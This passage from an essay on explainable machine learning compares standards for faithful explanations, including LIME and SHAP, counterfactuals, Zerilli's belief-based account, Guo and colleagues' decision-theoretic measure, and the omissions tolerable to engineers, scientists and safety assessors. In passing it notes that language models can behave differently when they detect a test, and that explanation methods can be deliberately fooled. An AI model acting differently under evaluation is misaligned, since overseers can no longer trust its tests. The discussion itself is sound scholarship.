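|---|---|
| Mapping | The explanation gives the same output as the original system for every input |
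| Elimination | Removing any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged |
| Probabilistic | One of the other rules holds with at least a chosen probability |

Elimination is demanding because researchers have to remove features in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose a network rejects an applicant for being under 25 and for living in a certain postcode, either of which would be enough, but the explanation lists only debt. Removing either age or postcode alone changes nothing, so the mistake shows up only when a researcher removes both. With 20 supposedly irrelevant features, there are more than a million combinations to try. Researchers also have to decide what to put in place of a removed feature, which greatly affected the circuit scores that Miller and colleagues examined.

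LIME and SHAP do badly on this test. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best method of this kind agreed with the original system only about 85 per cent of the time. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. The probabilistic rule may be enough for debugging, but Sullivan thinks even a probability of 0.8 may be too low for people who want to know the actual reason for a decision.

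A counterfactual explanation, such as "with debts of £9,000 you would have got the loan", is true because it comes from running the lender's network, but someone has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to show. A method that mentions only things applicants can change will leave out the applicant's sex, even if it mattered most. Whether the explanation is good advice also depends on facts outside the network. An applicant who sells a van to pay off debts may lose income as a result, and most of these methods ignore such connections.

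Sullivan's verdict depends partly on how strictly she applies the rules. The gas law would also fail the mapping rule if "every input" included very high pressures, where physicists use other equations. A fairer test would apply the rule only within the range an explanation is meant to cover, so someone has to state that range. For the linear loan formula, the range might be debts from 8 to 12, where the required income is never wrong by more than 1.

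Sullivan also suggests combining several imperfect explanations, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. An attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, so a combination of the two would be harder to manipulate. Someone would still have to decide which explanation to believe when they conflict, and Sullivan notes that several explanations can confuse people.

### Reasons in everyday terms

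In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli asks much less of an explanation, arguing that one is often good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and predicts what the system will do. Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals can meet both conditions, as Dennett's intentional stance suggests. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what it believed and what it was trying to protect, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Similarly, if the wolf classifier "believes" that snow means a wolf, people can see that its reason is bad. Zerilli also thinks that machines doing human jobs should normally meet the same standard of explanation as the people they replace.

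Zerilli cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as evidence that a few beliefs can be enough to predict a complex tool. They found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. This doesn't show that the formula predicts COMPAS's own scores, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals. Zerilli also thinks that an explanation based on race would be valuable if it predicted risk scores accurately, although he agrees that it would be somewhat misleading when the model uses only age and record. His view goes too far when the explanation is for a defendant, who would end up challenging the use of an input that the model doesn't have.

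The comparison with people also assumes that machines are too simple to have ulterior motives. That assumption was reasonable for the tools Zerilli discusses, which score prisoners or loan applicants, but it is harder to accept for language models that can behave differently when they detect a test. A language model's account of its own reasons can also be wrong without a motive to deceive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when it had added the numbers another way.

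### Measuring how much an explanation helps

If an explanation is good enough only for some purpose, researchers can specify the purpose and measure how well the explanation serves it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) does this with decision theory. It requires a list of possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score for each action in each state.

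One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The score is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if there is no biopsy. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else does best by never doing a biopsy, which scores 0.5. Suppose also that the patients' data, used perfectly, would divide them into two equal groups with risks of 70 and 10 per cent. Doing biopsies only on the first group scores an average of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.60, so no explanation of these data can be worth more than 0.10 to someone who already makes the best choice without them. If doctors score 0.55 unaided, and their decisions contain no information beyond these data, an explanation can add at most 0.05. If a randomised trial then shows that an explanation raises their score to 0.57, its value is 0.02.

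Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to a perfect reasoner who already has the input data and the model's prediction, because a program computes the explanation from them. The explanation's value comes entirely from helping people use information they would otherwise miss.

They then reanalysed two studies in which people worked with an AI system. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive.

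| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words that mattered to the model | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words chosen at random | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | |

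People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had plenty of room to improve. On the other task, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this by first testing people without explanations.

The random highlights contained no information about the model, yet they helped almost as much as the real ones. They may have made people read more carefully or follow the AI's prediction more often. Either way, an explanation can improve decisions without accurately describing the system.

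### Which omissions matter to whom

Someone contesting a decision needs the reason for that one decision. According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, knowing the rationale for an outcome allows people to question and challenge it. The explanation can leave out anything that would not have changed the outcome, including how the system treats other applicants. But it must include any input that did affect the outcome, especially one that the law forbids using. An explanation that is right for 99 per cent of applicants is useless to the other 1 per cent. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adds that people with no interest in a model's internals may still need an explanation based on them, because tests of inputs and outputs can miss things.

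An engineer can accept a much less reliable explanation, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. An engineer looking for the adder's lost carry can ignore the 5,500 pairs that involve no carrying. But the shortest explanation isn't always the most helpful. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which a language model, standing in for a human, had to work out whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Three internal features contained nearly all the useful information, but giving the simulated auditor those three raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while giving it five raised it by 4. Human engineers may respond differently.

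A scientist looking for general laws can leave out the peculiarities of one network. The adder's 300 mistakes may not matter to someone studying how networks learn arithmetic, though a general account should cover them if other networks make the same mistakes. The scientist still has to state the range over which the law holds. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) calls this standard "bounded factivity", meaning truth within stated limits, which researchers check by experiment. The standard excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, so the random highlights that helped people judge hotel reviews would not qualify.

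The scientist must also say whether the law is about the network or about the world. Zerilli describes a system that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. The scientist can leave out the treatment when explaining what the system learned, but leaving it out when explaining pneumonia would suggest that asthma protects people.

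An assessor who must rule out rare harm can tolerate the fewest omissions in an explanation. An account that matches 99 per cent of a model's outputs leaves 10,000 unexplained in a million uses. If the model does something dangerous ten times in those million uses, all ten could be among the 10,000 without changing the account's score. To leave fewer than ten outputs unexplained, the account would have to match more than 99.999 per cent. Testing the model directly also takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that the model does something dangerous less than once in 100,000 uses, the assessor needs about 300,000 random tests that resemble real use, with no dangerous results.

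The account can still save the assessor work if it runs as a program and never gives a dangerous output itself. Every dangerous output of the model is then a case where the model and the account disagree, so the assessor can examine those 10,000 cases instead of all one million. This covers only past uses. For future uses, the assessor would have to keep running both and stop the model whenever they disagreed, or obtain a proof like those of Gross and colleagues, who assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out.

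### Useful explanations can still be false

Serving its user's purpose does not always make an explanation good. The random highlights helped people judge reviews, but anyone who took them to show which words the model relied on would have been wrong. Usefulness supports a claim about a system's internals only if the use would probably fail were the claim false. If an engineer repairs the unit that supposedly loses the carry and the adder then gets 47 + 58 right, that is good evidence for the explanation. A shopkeeper's satisfaction with "it adds" is not evidence that the network carries, because the shopkeeper would be just as satisfied if it reached the right sums another way.

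Explanations also reach people they were not written for. Advice to reduce debts to £9,000 may be what a loan applicant needs, but an auditor who reads it as the reason for the rejection could miss discrimination. Guo and colleagues can allow for some uncertainty about purpose by calculating an explanation's value under every scoring rule in a class and taking the worst result. This helps when nobody is sure how bad each kind of mistake would be, but not when someone later uses the explanation to answer a different question.

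Users may not know which idealisation they have accepted. Sullivan attributes much of the gas law's success to its audience, who know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. A loan applicant who sees a bar chart from LIME usually has no such knowledge. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue, and show in a user study, that people tend to overtrust explanations that follow good practice, which makes deceptive ones easy to produce. Explanations can also mislead without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces misleading explanations partly to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities.

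Researchers could measure how much it helps to state an explanation's limits by extending the kind of trial that Guo and colleagues describe. One group would see only the explanation, and another would also see a statement of its range and what it leaves out. Both groups would then make decisions inside and outside that range. With the loan formula, for example, some participants would advise an applicant with debts of 20. If the second group did better only on cases outside the range, the statement would be valuable even though it didn't help with the decisions the explanation was written for.
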